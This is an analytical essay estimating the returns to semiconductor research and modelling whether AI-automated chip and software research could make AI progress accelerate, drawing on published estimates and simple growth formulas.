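The next table shows how much the estimated gain per doubling of research effort depends on the measure of chip progress and on how fast research grew. The growth rates in the first four rows of the GPU and transistor data come from Bloom and colleagues and from Epoch. The last row uses Epoch's newest data, which cover the AI chips that firms bought.

| Measure of progress | Doubling time | Growth a year | r if research grew 5% a year | r at 7% | r at 10% |
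|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per processor, 1971–2014 | 2 years | 35% | 6.9 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Performance per dollar, all GPUs, 2006–2021 | 2.5 years | 28% | 5.5 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Performance per dollar, top GPUs, 2006–2021 | 2.95 years | 23% | 4.7 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Performance per dollar, GPUs common in machine learning, 2006–2021 | 2.07 years | 33% | 6.7 | 4.8 | 3.3 |
| Performance per dollar, AI chips sold in 2023–2025 | 1.7 years | 40% | 8.0 | 5.7 | 4.0 |

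Transistor counts can overstate progress. Bloom and colleagues describe their result in terms of density, but they use the number of transistors on a chip, which also rises when chips get bigger. A chip with twice the transistors at twice the price gives the buyer no more transistors per dollar. Performance per chip can overstate progress in the same way. NVIDIA's GB300 is about 200 times as fast as the P100 from 2016, according to Epoch AI, but it costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation. Performance therefore doubled 7.6 times and performance per dollar 5.2 times, so a researcher who ignored price would get an r nearly 50% higher.

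The number format used to measure performance matters about as much. Computers can store a number in 64, 32, 16 or fewer bits, and chips can do arithmetic faster on shorter numbers. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) covers chips from the mid-2000s to 2025. The chips' 16-bit performance doubled every 1.44 years, their 32-bit performance every 1.69 years, and their 64-bit performance every 2.06 to 3.79 years. With the same research input, r is 17% higher for 16-bit arithmetic than for 32-bit, and up to 2.6 times as high as for 64-bit. Memory improved more slowly than arithmetic. A chip does no useful work while it waits for data, so peak speeds probably overstate what AI developers gained.

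Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2026) uses 32-bit speeds, even though developers now mostly train AI in shorter formats. An estimate of r from this series would therefore miss some of the computation that AI developers got for their money. But it isn't obvious that a forecast should include gains from shorter formats. Going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings and leaves little left to cut, so an r that includes those gains is accurate for the past but too high for the future.

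Gains from specialisation are also limited, because designers can devote more of a chip to the matrix arithmetic that AI needs only until the whole chip is doing it. In Epoch AI's price data, the GPUs common in machine learning doubled their performance per dollar every 2.07 years, compared with every 2.5 years for GPUs in general. I would guess that specialisation accounts for part of that difference, though the doubling times don't show how much.

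### Whose research counts?

Bloom and colleagues counted research in several ways. In the "narrow" versions, they multiplied each firm's budget by the share of its patents that were in semiconductors. The "broad" version counts all research by semiconductor firms and uses patents only to split up conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba. They also tried giving half weight to conglomerates and to newer firms that focus on memory chips or chips for televisions and cars. The last column converts each version to r, using 35% growth in transistor counts.

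| Research counted | Increase, 1971–2014 | Growth a year | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| Narrow | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.3 |
| Narrow, half weight for conglomerates | 11-fold | 5.6% | 6.3 |
| Broad, half weight for conglomerates | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Intel only (narrow) | 347-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 |

The bottom row reflects Intel's growth more than the productivity of chip research. In 1971 Intel did an estimated 0.4% of the sector's research, and it became one of the largest firms in the industry while learning from everyone else's work. Its research therefore grew much faster than the sector's. The 7.3 is probably too high because the narrow method understates research growth. Under that method, the share of Intel's research that counts falls from 75% in 1970 to 8% in 2010, because its patents moved into other categories. Some of those later patents must have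 covered chip design, which makes chips faster even when the manufacturing process stays the same.

None of these versions includes universities, government laboratories or other industries. Bloom and colleagues say that discoveries from outside, such as a new material, don't weaken their argument, because outside help would make chip research look more productive and they found that its productivity fell. This supports their claim that ideas are getting harder to find, but it doesn't justify using r to forecast what chip research can do alone, because r includes gains that came from elsewhere. If chip progress depended equally on the firms' own research and on outside research, and both grew at the same rate, expanding only the firms' research would give an r of about 2.5.

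The growth rate of outside research also matters. Bui (2025), in slides on *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, summarises its authors' reply to critics that missing inputs would bias the result only if they had grown more slowly than the measured ones. Suppose that in 1971 the sector benefited from as much outside research as it did itself, and that this outside research never grew. Total research would then have risen 9.5-fold instead of 18-fold, and r with respect to the total would be 6.7. Similarly, if the data leave out some of the research that small firms did in the 1970s, research grew less than 18-fold and r is above 5.1. To limit this error, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* includes firms that have since faded, such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor.

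A mismatch between the measures of research and progress can also distort r. If progress is measured on AI chips, the research counted should be the research that helps AI chips, which may have grown much faster than semiconductor research in general. Suppose research grew 5% a year across the sector, but the part relevant to AI chips grew 15%. If performance per dollar grew 33% a year, the sector-wide rate gives an r of 6.7 and the AI chip rate gives 2.2. The true value should be somewhere in between, since AI chips also benefit from general advances in manufacturing.

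### Dollars, people and statistics

Bloom and colleagues measure research in people and Davidson measures it in inflation-adjusted dollars, so their values of r are slightly different quantities. Wages usually rise faster than prices, so a research budget has to grow faster in real terms than the number of people it pays for. If wages outpaced prices by 1% a year, the 6.8% growth in effective researchers would be 7.8% growth in real spending, and the Moore's Law estimate of r would drop from 5.1 to 4.5.

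Spending has an advantage over headcount as a measure of research effort. Less talented researchers generally earn less, so when a firm expands by hiring weaker people, its spending grows less than its staff. But as more people go to college, the average graduate may become less exceptional. If so, the pay of a graduate of constant ability rose faster than the wage series suggests, the effective number of researchers grew more slowly than 18-fold, and r is too low. Bloom and colleagues repeated their calculations with GDP per person in place of graduate pay and got similar results.

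The bigger statistical problem is that research spending and chip performance both grew along smooth exponential curves. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) surveys the methods for measuring returns to research and warns that sparse data, a misspecified model and strong correlation between inputs and outputs can all make the estimates highly uncertain. Correlation is a particular problem for chips because the industry never halved its research, which would have helped show how much performance depends on it.

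Causation also runs from chip performance to research effort, because better chips sell well and the revenue pays for more research. If performance would have improved somewhat even with less research, for example because factories learn from experience, then dividing the performance trend by the research trend overstates the gains from research. The estimates above don't show how large this error is.

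### Has r been falling?

Epoch's newest series covers the AI chips that firms bought from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. For each quarter, Epoch divides the combined performance of the chips sold by the money spent on them in constant 2025 dollars. It measures performance as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so using fewer bits per number doesn't by itself count as a gain. Performance per dollar grew 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%.

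The series is uneven and covers only three years. Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives growth of about 40% a year instead of 49%.

Prices and export rules also affect the series. Epoch prices NVIDIA's chips at what customers pay, including NVIDIA's large profit margin, but Google's and Amazon's chips at roughly what those companies pay their manufacturing partners. Partly for that reason, Google's TPU v6e delivers almost six times as much performance per dollar as NVIDIA's H100 on this measure. If buyers switched from the H100 to the TPU, measured progress would jump without any new research. The H20, a slower chip that NVIDIA made to comply with American export limits on China, lowered the average. It delivered about a third of the H100's performance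 per dollar and took up about a tenth of spending in early 2025. Without it, the average for that quarter would have been about a tenth higher.

Growth of 49% a year is equivalent to a continuous rate of 40%, with a confidence interval of 31% to 51%. The earlier figure for GPUs common in machine learning was 33%, within that interval. Chip progress has therefore not slowed, and r could have fallen only if research grew faster than before. To keep r at 5.2, cumulative research would have had to grow by about 8% a year, or between 6% and 10% given the uncertainty in the price data.

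Epoch's data don't include research spending, so they can't show which side of that threshold the industry was on. But cumulative research responds slowly to new spending. Even if spending growth across the whole sector had jumped from 5% to 17%, growth in cumulative research would have taken about five years to reach 8%. So a large fall in r looks unlikely if total semiconductor research is the right input. If research on AI chips alone is the right input, r could have fallen considerably, because that research started small and could have grown much faster.

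### Do the returns carry over to AI researchers?

All these estimates come from research budgets that grew gradually and paid for people and equipment together. AI would change both conditions.

The industry took 43 years to increase its research 18-fold, while AI might do the same within a few years. Bloom and colleagues expect more duplication when research doubles in a single year than when it grows slowly. If so, a sudden surge would have a lower λ than a gradual expansion, and progress would speed up less than the long-run trend suggests. The historical data can't show how much less, because chip research has never had a surge like that.

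Automated researchers also add labor without adding cleanrooms, test wafers or lithography machines. Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by dividing a budget by a salary, which counts spending on equipment as if it paid for more researchers. The r of 5 is therefore the return when labor and equipment grow together. The return on labor alone would be lower, by an amount that depends on how much chip progress relies on physical experiments. Davidson lowers his own estimate to account for this before using it in a forecast.

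A human workforce that grows 18-fold has to hire less talented people along the way, whereas a firm can run 18 equally good copies of its best AI researcher. An r from a plain headcount would therefore understate what AI copies could do. Bloom and colleagues partly correct for weaker hires by weighting researchers by pay, so an r from their data already describes researchers of roughly constant quality. But 18 copies of the same model may also have the same ideas and make the same mistakes, which is the kind of duplication that λ measures. Human researchers with different training would partly avoid this.

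## Could automated chip research alone keep AI progress accelerating?

Automated chip research alone could keep AI progress accelerating if the historical returns hold. Chip performance has doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort, and at that rate AI would need to do only about a fifth of chip research for progress to keep speeding up. But the figure of five is for human researchers whose equipment budgets grew along with their numbers, and it may not apply to AI researchers. Even if progress does accelerate, how sharply depends on λ, which nobody has measured for chips.

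### What "alone" means

Chip research is the only source of AI progress if software efficiency, real spending on AI chips and the number of human chip researchers all stay fixed. Hardware quality (H) still improves, so the same budget runs more AI researchers each year.

Nobody expects chips to be the only thing improving, since developers would also keep improving their software. Considering chip research alone still helps test whether the chip loop could keep AI progress accelerating without the other loops. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* instead considers software improving alone.

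With spending fixed, AI labour is proportional to H only if H covers everything the budget pays for. The historical price data cover chips but not electricity or buildings. Suppose chips are 60% of the cost of a data centre. If a new chip is twice as fast at the same price and power, the budget buys twice the computation. If the same chip instead halves in price, the total cost falls by only 30%, and the budget buys 1.43 times as much. The same gain in chip price-performance therefore feeds the loop less when it comes from lower prices than when it comes from faster chips.

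### The 20% threshold

Suppose AI does a share f of the research and humans do the rest. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, a set of slides, combine the two kinds of labour like this:

effective research labour = (human labour)^(1−f) × (AI labour)^f

AI labour in their model is software efficiency multiplied by the number of chips and by the quality of each chip. With software, spending and human labour all fixed, AI labour rises in proportion to H, so effective research labour rises as H^f. Putting this into the law of motion gives:

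growth rate of H = constant × H^(f·λ − β)

The growth rate rises over time if f·λ is larger than β, or equivalently if f·r is above 1. With r at 5, f must be above 20%.

With λ = 1 and β = 0.2, each doubling of chip quality makes the next improvement about 15% harder to find. If AI does 10% of the research, the same doubling raises effective labour by only 7%, so growth slows. If AI does 20%, the two effects cancel and the growth rate stays constant. If AI does 30%, effective labour rises by 23% and growth speeds up.

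The slides reach this result from a more general condition that also covers the rest of the economy. With the parameter values their authors chose, growth explodes if

0.5·f(general research) + f(production) + f(software research) + 5·f(chip research) > 1

where each f is the share of that kind of work that AI does. If AI does nothing outside chip research, only the last term is left, and it exceeds 1 once AI does more than 20% of the work. In their 2026 working paper, Davidson and colleagues keep the value of 5, so the threshold is the same.

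Chip research is the only one of these activities that could meet the condition for accelerating growth by itself with partial automation. General research has an r of about 0.32, so automating all of it would get only halfway to meeting the condition. This also helps answer the slides' question of why mechanising agriculture wasn't enough to cause an explosion, even though tractors produced more food, which supported more people, who invented better tractors. One answer in the slides is that returns diminish much faster in most fields than in chips. Another is that agriculture may have put the economy on track for an explosion, since the condition is about whether growth accelerates, not when an explosion happens.

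### Haven't computers already automated a fifth of chip design?

Engineers once drew circuits by hand, and software now lays out billions of transistors. If automating 20% of chip research were enough to keep progress accelerating, one might expect chip progress to have taken off already.

The parameter f is the percentage by which effective research labour grows when AI labour grows by 1%, not the number of tasks AI performs. It can be small even when software performs nearly all the steps in laying out a circuit, because doing those steps a hundred times faster may barely speed up the project.

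The historical r also includes whatever design software has contributed. With r measured at 5, research budgets grew at a fifth of the rate of chip quality, g. If computers already had a weight of f in the research, better chips added f·g to the growth of effective labour. The true r then has to satisfy

g = r × (g/5 + f·g), or 1/r = 0.2 + f

If computers already had a weight of 10%, the true r is about 3.3 and the threshold is 30%. In general, AI has to take on 20 percentage points more of the research than computers did over the period used for the estimate. The existence of design software is therefore not evidence against the threshold, but today's design tools don't count towards those additional 20 points.

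### Just below the threshold

The 20% figure marks the point at which the loop can sustain itself without more people. Below it, the loop still amplifies whatever growth the human workforce provides. If the workforce grows at a rate n and AI does a share f of the work, the growth rate of chip quality settles at

r × (1 − f) × n / (1 − f·r)

With r at 5 and a workforce growing 7.4% a year, chips improve 37% a year without AI. If AI does 10% of the research, that rate rises toward 67% in the long run, but slowly. With λ at 1, it would reach only about 47% after ten years.

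Just above the threshold, the effect is still small. With λ = 1, β = 0.2 and AI doing 30% of the research, the first doubling of chip quality takes 21.7 months, compared with 22.5 months at a steady 37% a year. Each later doubling is about 7% faster than the one before. With only a few years of price data, an observer could not tell whether AI was doing 30% of the research or 10%.

### From 5 to 4

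In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson and colleagues estimate r for a loop in which AI does all the cognitive work. They call the paper a rough research note and say they are less confident in it than usual. They start with r = 5 and adjust it three times.

1. The historical r covers all the inputs to chip research, including equipment. They assume that human cognitive labour is 60% of the total, which lowers r to 3.
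2. Better chips also allow developers to train more capable models, as well as to run more copies. They estimate that this roughly doubles r, to 6.
3. Returns will fall as researchers use up the easier ideas, which they think might lower r to 4.

They then mention a further reduction, which they don't quantify, because some experts believe chips are approaching the fundamental limits of the current technology. They conclude that r is "comfortably above 1".

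The next table shows how each adjustment changes the threshold and the speed of the loop, starting from λ = 1 and β = 0.2. The last column gives the time until the formula reaches infinity, assuming that AI does all the cognitive work, chips initially improve 37% a year, and there are no delays or physical limits. These times are illustrative, not forecasts.

| Adjustment | What changes in the formula | r | Share of cognitive work AI must do | Years to infinity |
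|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical estimate | Nothing | 5 | 20% | 3.4 |
| Cognitive share of 60% | Exponent on AI labour falls from 1 to 0.6 | 3 | 33% | 6.8 |
| More capable models | Exponent rises from 0.6 to 1.2 | 6 | 17% | 2.7 |
| Falling returns | β rises from 0.2 to 0.3 | 4 | 25% | 3.0 |

The adjustments nearly cancel, so r changes little. The research note's 4 and the slides' 5 are close, but they aren't independent estimates, because both start from much the same historical figure and Davidson worked on both.

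### Is the cognitive share 60%?

Davidson and colleagues assume the 60% labour share. The slides use a capital share of 10% for research across the whole economy, which would lower r from 5 to 4.5 instead of 3. Chip research depends on far more expensive equipment than most research, so a labour share of 60% is more plausible than 90%.

The conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact figure. With the other two adjustments, r stays above 1 as long as cognitive work is more than 15% of the total.

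A bigger problem is that labour's share could change. Multiplying r by 0.6 is correct if labour and equipment substitute for each other fairly easily. If they don't, equipment becomes the constraint as AI labour increases. With the substitution parameter of −0.5 from Davidson's simulation model, a tenfold increase in labour with no new equipment would lower labour's share from 60% to 32%, and r from 3 to 1.6. Estimating how much the remaining physical work would hold back AI requires evidence about how chip research proceeds.

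### Do better chips count twice?

The second adjustment has the largest effect and the weakest support. If a developer's budget buys chips of twice the quality, the developer can run twice as many AI researchers and also use twice as much computation to train each model. Davidson earlier estimated that doubling training compute doubles useful output per operation one to two times. The research note uses the lower value, so each doubling of H doubles AI labour twice, and AI labour grows as H².

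This argument changes the link from chips to labour but leaves the returns to research, r, the same. The acceleration condition becomes 2·f·r > 1. Calling this a doubling of r is convenient shorthand, but the evidence that could confirm or refute it is about how much better AI gets at research when developers train it with more compute, not about chip research.

A fixed exchange rate between training and copies is hard to defend over a wide range. By this rule, GPT-3 would produce 300 times as much per operation as GPT-2 because it used 300 times as much training compute. That figure is far too low for tasks that GPT-2 couldn't do at all, since no number of copies would have been enough, and far too high for simple tasks that both models could do.

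In the hardware-only case, software stays fixed, including training methods and the environments in which models practise. Ord doubts that even unlimited compute would make current systems good at work whose quality no algorithm can score. Some chip research is easy to score, such as designing circuit layouts that a simulator can test. But judging a new manufacturing process takes physical trials, so extra training compute may help much less there.

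However, Ord thinks models that count only copies give something like a lower bound, because AI researchers could work on becoming more intelligent as well as more numerous. He calls these models of a "labour explosion". A commenter on Kannegieter's review argued that making each researcher faster adds no duplicated work. If the same is true of making researchers more capable, the research note's adjustment is too small.

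So the adjustment is probably above zero, but the estimate of its size is close to a guess. Leaving it out while keeping the other two lowers r to 2. At that value, AI would have to do half of the cognitive work before progress accelerated, and the formula would reach infinity in 9 years instead of 3.

If the historical r is 5, progress accelerates with or without this step. Without it, the remaining adjustments multiply the historical r by 0.4, so the historical r must exceed 2.5 for progress to accelerate. The lower figure of 2.2, for research on AI chips alone, gives a final r of 0.9 without the step and 1.8 with it, so progress accelerates only with the step.

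### Are returns falling?

β already makes each doubling of chip quality harder than the last. An r that falls over time is a stronger claim, that the difficulty itself grows faster as chips improve. Davidson, Halperin and Houlden considered the possibility in an appendix to the slides and concluded that this doesn't appear to have happened for Moore's Law. The historical record therefore gives little reason to cut r from 6 to 4.

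Physical limits are a better reason to lower r, but a single lower value represents them poorly. An r that stays at 6 for ten doublings and then collapses has very different consequences from an r of 4 throughout. The important quantity is how many doublings chips have left before the returns run out.

Ord also argues that if growth doesn't have to follow an exact power law, we can't infer from returns over any finite period whether a process would go on to infinity. Even the half-century record of Moore's Law covers only chips that people have already built.

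### Why only 65%?

Davidson and colleagues estimate a "very roughly ~65%" chance that the chip technology loop alone would drive accelerating progress. They set aside human obstacles such as regulation, so their overall probability is lower.

The 65% probability is surprisingly low for an r of 4. The three adjustments lower 4.3, the bottom of the historical range, to 3.4, and lower the 2.2 for AI chip research to 1.8, so both stay above the threshold for acceleration. Errors in measuring r are therefore unlikely to account for most of the remaining 35%. The authors give the software loop about 50%, although they estimate its r at 1.2, barely above the threshold. An r more than three times as high adds only 15 percentage points.

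The other doubts must be about whether the argument applies at all. Davidson and colleagues name two that could weaken several loops at once. Extra compute might not produce extra intelligence, and extra intelligence might not help research much if something other than thinking is already the constraint. Both bear directly on whether better chips count twice. The experts' warnings about physical limits raise another doubt. Someone who thinks chip research is mostly limited by experiments could accept every number in the chain and still put the probability well below 65%.

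### The same r at very different speeds

If AI does all the research, each doubling of H multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). Starting from a growth rate g, the formula reaches infinity after

1 / (g × (λ − β)) years, which equals 1 / (g × λ × (1 − 1/r))

Once r is well above 1, its exact value has little effect on how soon progress would become fast. Raising r from 4 to 6 with λ fixed shortens the time by only 10%, whereas lowering λ from 1 to 0.4 makes it two and a half times as long. Much of the debate about chips concerns r, but λ matters more for the timing.

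The table shows the effect of λ with r at about 5. In every row, AI does all the research and takes over when growth is 37% a year, the rate Davidson and colleagues use for recent chips. The values of λ are 1 (no duplicated work), Davidson's default of 0.7, *GATE*'s 0.4 for labour and Kannegieter's 0.1. Again, the figures are calculated from the formula alone, without delays or physical limits.

| λ | β | Growth rate after each doubling of H | First four doublings, in months | Years to infinity |
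|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | × 1.74 | 17, 10, 6, 3 | 3.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.14 | × 1.47 | 19, 13, 9, 6 | 4.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.077 | × 1.25 | 20, 16, 13, 10 | 8.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | × 1.06 | 22, 21, 20, 19 | 34 |

At a steady 37% a year, chips double every 22.5 months. With λ at 0.1, the loop would meet the acceleration condition by as wide a margin as in any other row, but after four doublings, chips would still be improving at close to the old pace. We can estimate only r from the history of chips, so we can't use that history to determine which row is right.

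If the 37% is a year-on-year increase, which is equivalent to a continuous rate of about 31%, the formula reaches infinity after 4.0 years when λ is 1 and after 9.8 years when λ is 0.4.

The other large uncertainty is how much research labour AI supplies when it takes over. The table assumes it supplies exactly as much as humans did, so research doesn't speed up at first. If AI instead supplies ten times as much, the time to infinity falls from 3.4 years to four months with λ at 1 and from 8.4 years to 3.3 with λ at 0.4, but only from 34 years to 27 with λ at 0.1. A low λ therefore weakens both the initial speed-up and the acceleration that follows.

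These dates become absurd if taken literally. With software and spending fixed, chips have to supply the whole thousandfold increase in effective compute needed for a capability jump like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. With λ at 1, the first such jump would take 3.4 years and the second five days, less time than a factory needs to make a single chip. With λ at 0.4, the first would take 7.5 years and the second about 10 months, barely enough time to put a new design into production.

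Chips may run out of room for improvement even sooner. Davidson and colleagues define accelerating progress as each thousandfold jump happening faster than the last, so acceleration requires at least two jumps. Under *GATE*'s ceiling, chips can improve 100,000-fold, which is enough for one thousandfold jump and only two-thirds of another on a log scale.

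## What happens when the chip and software loops run together?

The chip and software loops can accelerate AI progress more easily together than either can alone, because progress in one supplies AI researchers to the other. If the historical returns hold, progress keeps speeding up once AI does about a sixth of the research in both software and chips, whereas the software loop alone would require almost full automation of software research. The chip loop contributes most of the combined feedback strength. Most of the early speed comes from the software loop, though the returns to software research are harder to estimate.

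### How each loop feeds the other

A chip that does twice the computation per dollar lets a developer run twice as many AI software researchers on the same budget. It also allows more experiments, which matter because researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether an idea works. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. New hardware can also make new software improvements possible, such as algorithms written for a particular chip design. Davidson and colleagues therefore expect better chips to revive software progress even after the software loop has levelled off.

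In the other direction, an algorithm that does the same work with half the computation lets the same chips run twice as many AI chip designers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that one leading developer's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, once AI reaches expert level at roughly today's running costs. Leading AI companies employ thousands. The AI researchers could also work on chips, although much of the knowledge they would need belongs to other firms.

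Software research and chip research also compete for the same compute. In the equations, splitting it differently changes how fast each loop starts but not whether they accelerate together. Davidson and colleagues expect anyone in a hurry to begin with software, which brings gains soonest, and to move to chip design as those gains run out.

### The two-sector condition

In their 2026 working paper with the economist Anton Korinek, Davidson and colleagues give each sector its own law of motion. If S is software efficiency, a simplified version is:

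growth rate of S = constant × H^φS × S^(−βS)

growth rate of H = constant × S^φH × H^(−βH)

The exponent φS measures how much better chips speed up software research, and φH how much better software speeds up chip research. As before, βS and βH measure how quickly each kind of research gets harder as its own technology improves. Growth explodes when

βS · βH < φS · φH

The terms multiply because each sector's growth drives the other's. If software improves by 1% a year, chip growth settles at φH/βH percent a year, which in turn sustains software growth of φS/βS times that rate. If the resulting software growth is more than the original 1%, growth speeds up with each trip round the loop. A sector can also speed up its own progress, as when AI software researchers improve the software they run on. This effect is subtracted from the sector's β, and if β becomes negative, the sector accelerates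 even without the other.

Now suppose AI does a share fS of software research and a share fH of chip research. With a fixed budget, AI labour is proportional to S × H, and the condition simplifies to

fS · rS + fH · rH > 1

where rS and rH are the returns to research in the two sectors. So neither loop has to be strong enough by itself. If software's r is 0.6 and AI does all of the software research, the software loop fizzles. If chips have an r of 5 and AI does 10% of chip research, the chip loop fizzles too. Together they score 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, and progress accelerates.

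### Adding the rest of the economy

A richer economy also buys more chips, which run more AI workers. With this channel included, Davidson and colleagues get almost the same condition for explosive growth as in their slides, with 0.53 in place of 0.5 for general research:

1·fS + 5·fH + 0.53·fA + fY > 1

Here fA is AI's share of general research, meaning all research except software and chips, and fY is its share of producing goods and services. Production has a coefficient of 1 because it lacks the diminishing returns of research. If AI did all the work in the economy, twice as many AI workers would produce twice as much. General research's coefficient of 0.53 is higher than its r of about 0.32, presumably because a more productive economy also accumulates more capital.

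The column below for a chip r of 5 shows the paper's thresholds. The other two columns repeat the calculation with the lower values from the previous section, which are 4 after adjustments and 2.2 if only research on AI chips counts.

| Where AI does part of the work | Share needed, chip r = 5 | Chip r = 4 | Chip r = 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software research only | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
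| Chip research only | 20% | 25% | 45% |
| Software and chip research | 17% | 20% | 31% |
| All four sectors | 13% | 15% | 21% |

The threshold is about 100% for the software loop alone, 20% for the chip loop alone, and 17% for the two together, so adding software to chips lowers it by only three percentage points. Automating all software research contributes as much to meeting the condition as automating a fifth of chip research.

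The economic channel seems to contribute little, since it only lowers the threshold from 17% to 13%. But 1% of the world's paid labour costs about $500 billion a year, while 1% of semiconductor research costs less than $1 billion and counts five times as much in the formula. On these numbers, a small group of chip engineers matters more to the outcome than most of the workforce.

### How soon would growth explode?

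Davidson and colleagues also simulate the model. If AI does all software research and 5% of the work everywhere else, growth reaches infinity in about six years. If AI instead does the same share of the work in every sector, a share of 15% takes about 16 years and 20% takes about 9. (The paper's text gives these two dates the other way round, but the figure caption must be right, since more automation wouldn't delay the explosion.)

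These dates depend on how fast each technology is already improving as well as on the strength of the feedback. With 20% automation everywhere, the left-hand side of the condition is 1.51, compared with 1.33 in the scenario with full software automation, yet the explosion comes about three years later. Software is already improving much faster than chips, so a loop that runs mainly through software completes more doublings each year.

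A simplified calculation shows what chips contribute. Suppose AI takes over all software research and at first only matches the humans it replaces. Assume r = 1 and no duplicated work (λ = 1). Software efficiency initially triples every year, the rate Cunningham and colleagues use, and chips initially improve 37% a year. Spending and the number of human chip researchers stay fixed.

| Chip progress | Software doubling time at the start | After 2 years | After 4 years | After 6 years |
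|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 months | 7.6 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Humans do all chip research | 7.6 months | 3.8 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| AI does 5% of chip research | 7.6 months | 3.6 | 1.5 | 0.4 |

Growth becomes infinite after about seven years in the bottom row, close to the paper's six. It never does in the middle row, although the two rows are almost identical for the first two years. AI's 5% share of chip research therefore determines whether growth ever becomes infinite in the model, but most of the early acceleration comes from chip improvements that humans would have made anyway.

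Lowering λ to 0.4 in both sectors stretches these timelines as much as it did for chips alone, so the seven years become 17. Growth models also usually assume that research can absorb any number of workers. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this implausible, because extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks and recombine the results. On this view, automation would probably still lead to an explosion, but perhaps later. If a field could keep only a hundred times today's researchers busy, copies beyond that number would add nothing, and diminishing returns would slow progress.

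Several other assumptions make these dates illustrations, not forecasts. The formula keeps the automated shares fixed, but they would rise over time. As before, it has no delays or physical limits. Four years into my calculation, software is doubling every two months, which is less time than developers now need to train one leading model. The formula also lets abundant AI labour make up for scarce human labour, which overstates progress if research tasks are complements. Davidson and colleagues examined such bottlenecks and found that growth still explodes if automation spreads across tasks fast enough.

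### How strong is the software loop?

The working paper's value of 1 for software's r puts the software loop on the boundary between speeding up and slowing down. Davidson and colleagues cite two estimates whose ranges span 1. Epoch's range is 0.8 to 3.5 across several domains, and Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, for cognitive research alone. Chan and colleagues use central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed at those levels and nothing else interfered, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation.

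The range is wide partly because researchers disagree about how fast software has been improving. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) compares several measures. The compute needed to train an image recognition system to a fixed standard halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. For language models, the compute needed halved about every 8 months, with a confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The cost of running a model of a given quality halved every 3.6 months, but this figure includes cheaper hardware and lower profit margins as well as better software. Forethought settles on a halving time of about six months for both training and running models. These measures may understate progress because they don't fully capture new abilities, such as those that turned text predictors into useful assistants.

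Cunningham and colleagues estimate that training efficiency triples each year and assume that research effort does too, which gives an r of 1. They chose the figure for research effort because staff at leading developers have grown two- to threefold a year and the total supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold. If research effort still triples each year, the other estimates of software progress they list imply different values of r. One study found a 1.5-fold annual improvement for small models, which implies an r of 0.4, and 2.5-fold for the largest models, which implies 0.8. A recent estimate of tenfold for all software improvements implies 2.1. Changing only the estimate of software progress therefore reproduces much of the published range of r.

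Uncertainty about software's r matters less when chips are improving too. The next table assumes AI does all software research. The second column gives the rate at which software growth settles if humans keep chips improving at 37% a year and spending stays fixed. The last two columns give the share of chip research that AI must do for the joint loop to accelerate.

| Software r | Software growth a year, human chip research | AI share of chip research needed, chip r = 5 | Chip r = 2.2 |
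|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 25% | 12% | 27% |
| 0.6 | 56% | 8% | 18% |
| 0.8 | 148% | 4% | 9% |
| 1 | Keeps rising | Any | Any |

Today's software progress, a tripling every year, is a continuous rate of 110%. With r at 0.8, software would settle at a faster rate than this, even though the software loop is too weak to accelerate on its own. With r at 0.4, it would slow to less than a quarter of today's rate unless chip research were partly automated.

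The six-year simulation is less robust. With AI doing only 5% of the work outside software, the other sectors contribute 0.33 to the condition for an explosion, so software's r has to exceed about 0.67. If r were at the low end of the published range, the result would be a temporary speed-up instead of an explosion.

### Do experiments hold software back?

The main objection to a pure software explosion is that automation multiplies researchers but not the chips they need for experiments. A million AI researchers sharing today's computers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

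How much limited compute would slow software progress depends on how large a useful experiment has to be. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, software alone could not drive an explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow. It is unclear whether they do. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at large scale, but researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small models and may get better at it. Forethought adds that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments each year.

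Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how easily AI developers can replace compute with researchers by looking at how developers responded to changing prices, but Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive. They suggest that developers could run their own experiments, or ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

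Better chips would ease the shortage if a useful experiment has a fixed size, because the same budget would buy more experiments. They wouldn't if experiments have to grow with the largest training runs and developers use all the gains for larger runs. Developers could keep their runs smaller, but they would then give up some of the capability that better chips offer.

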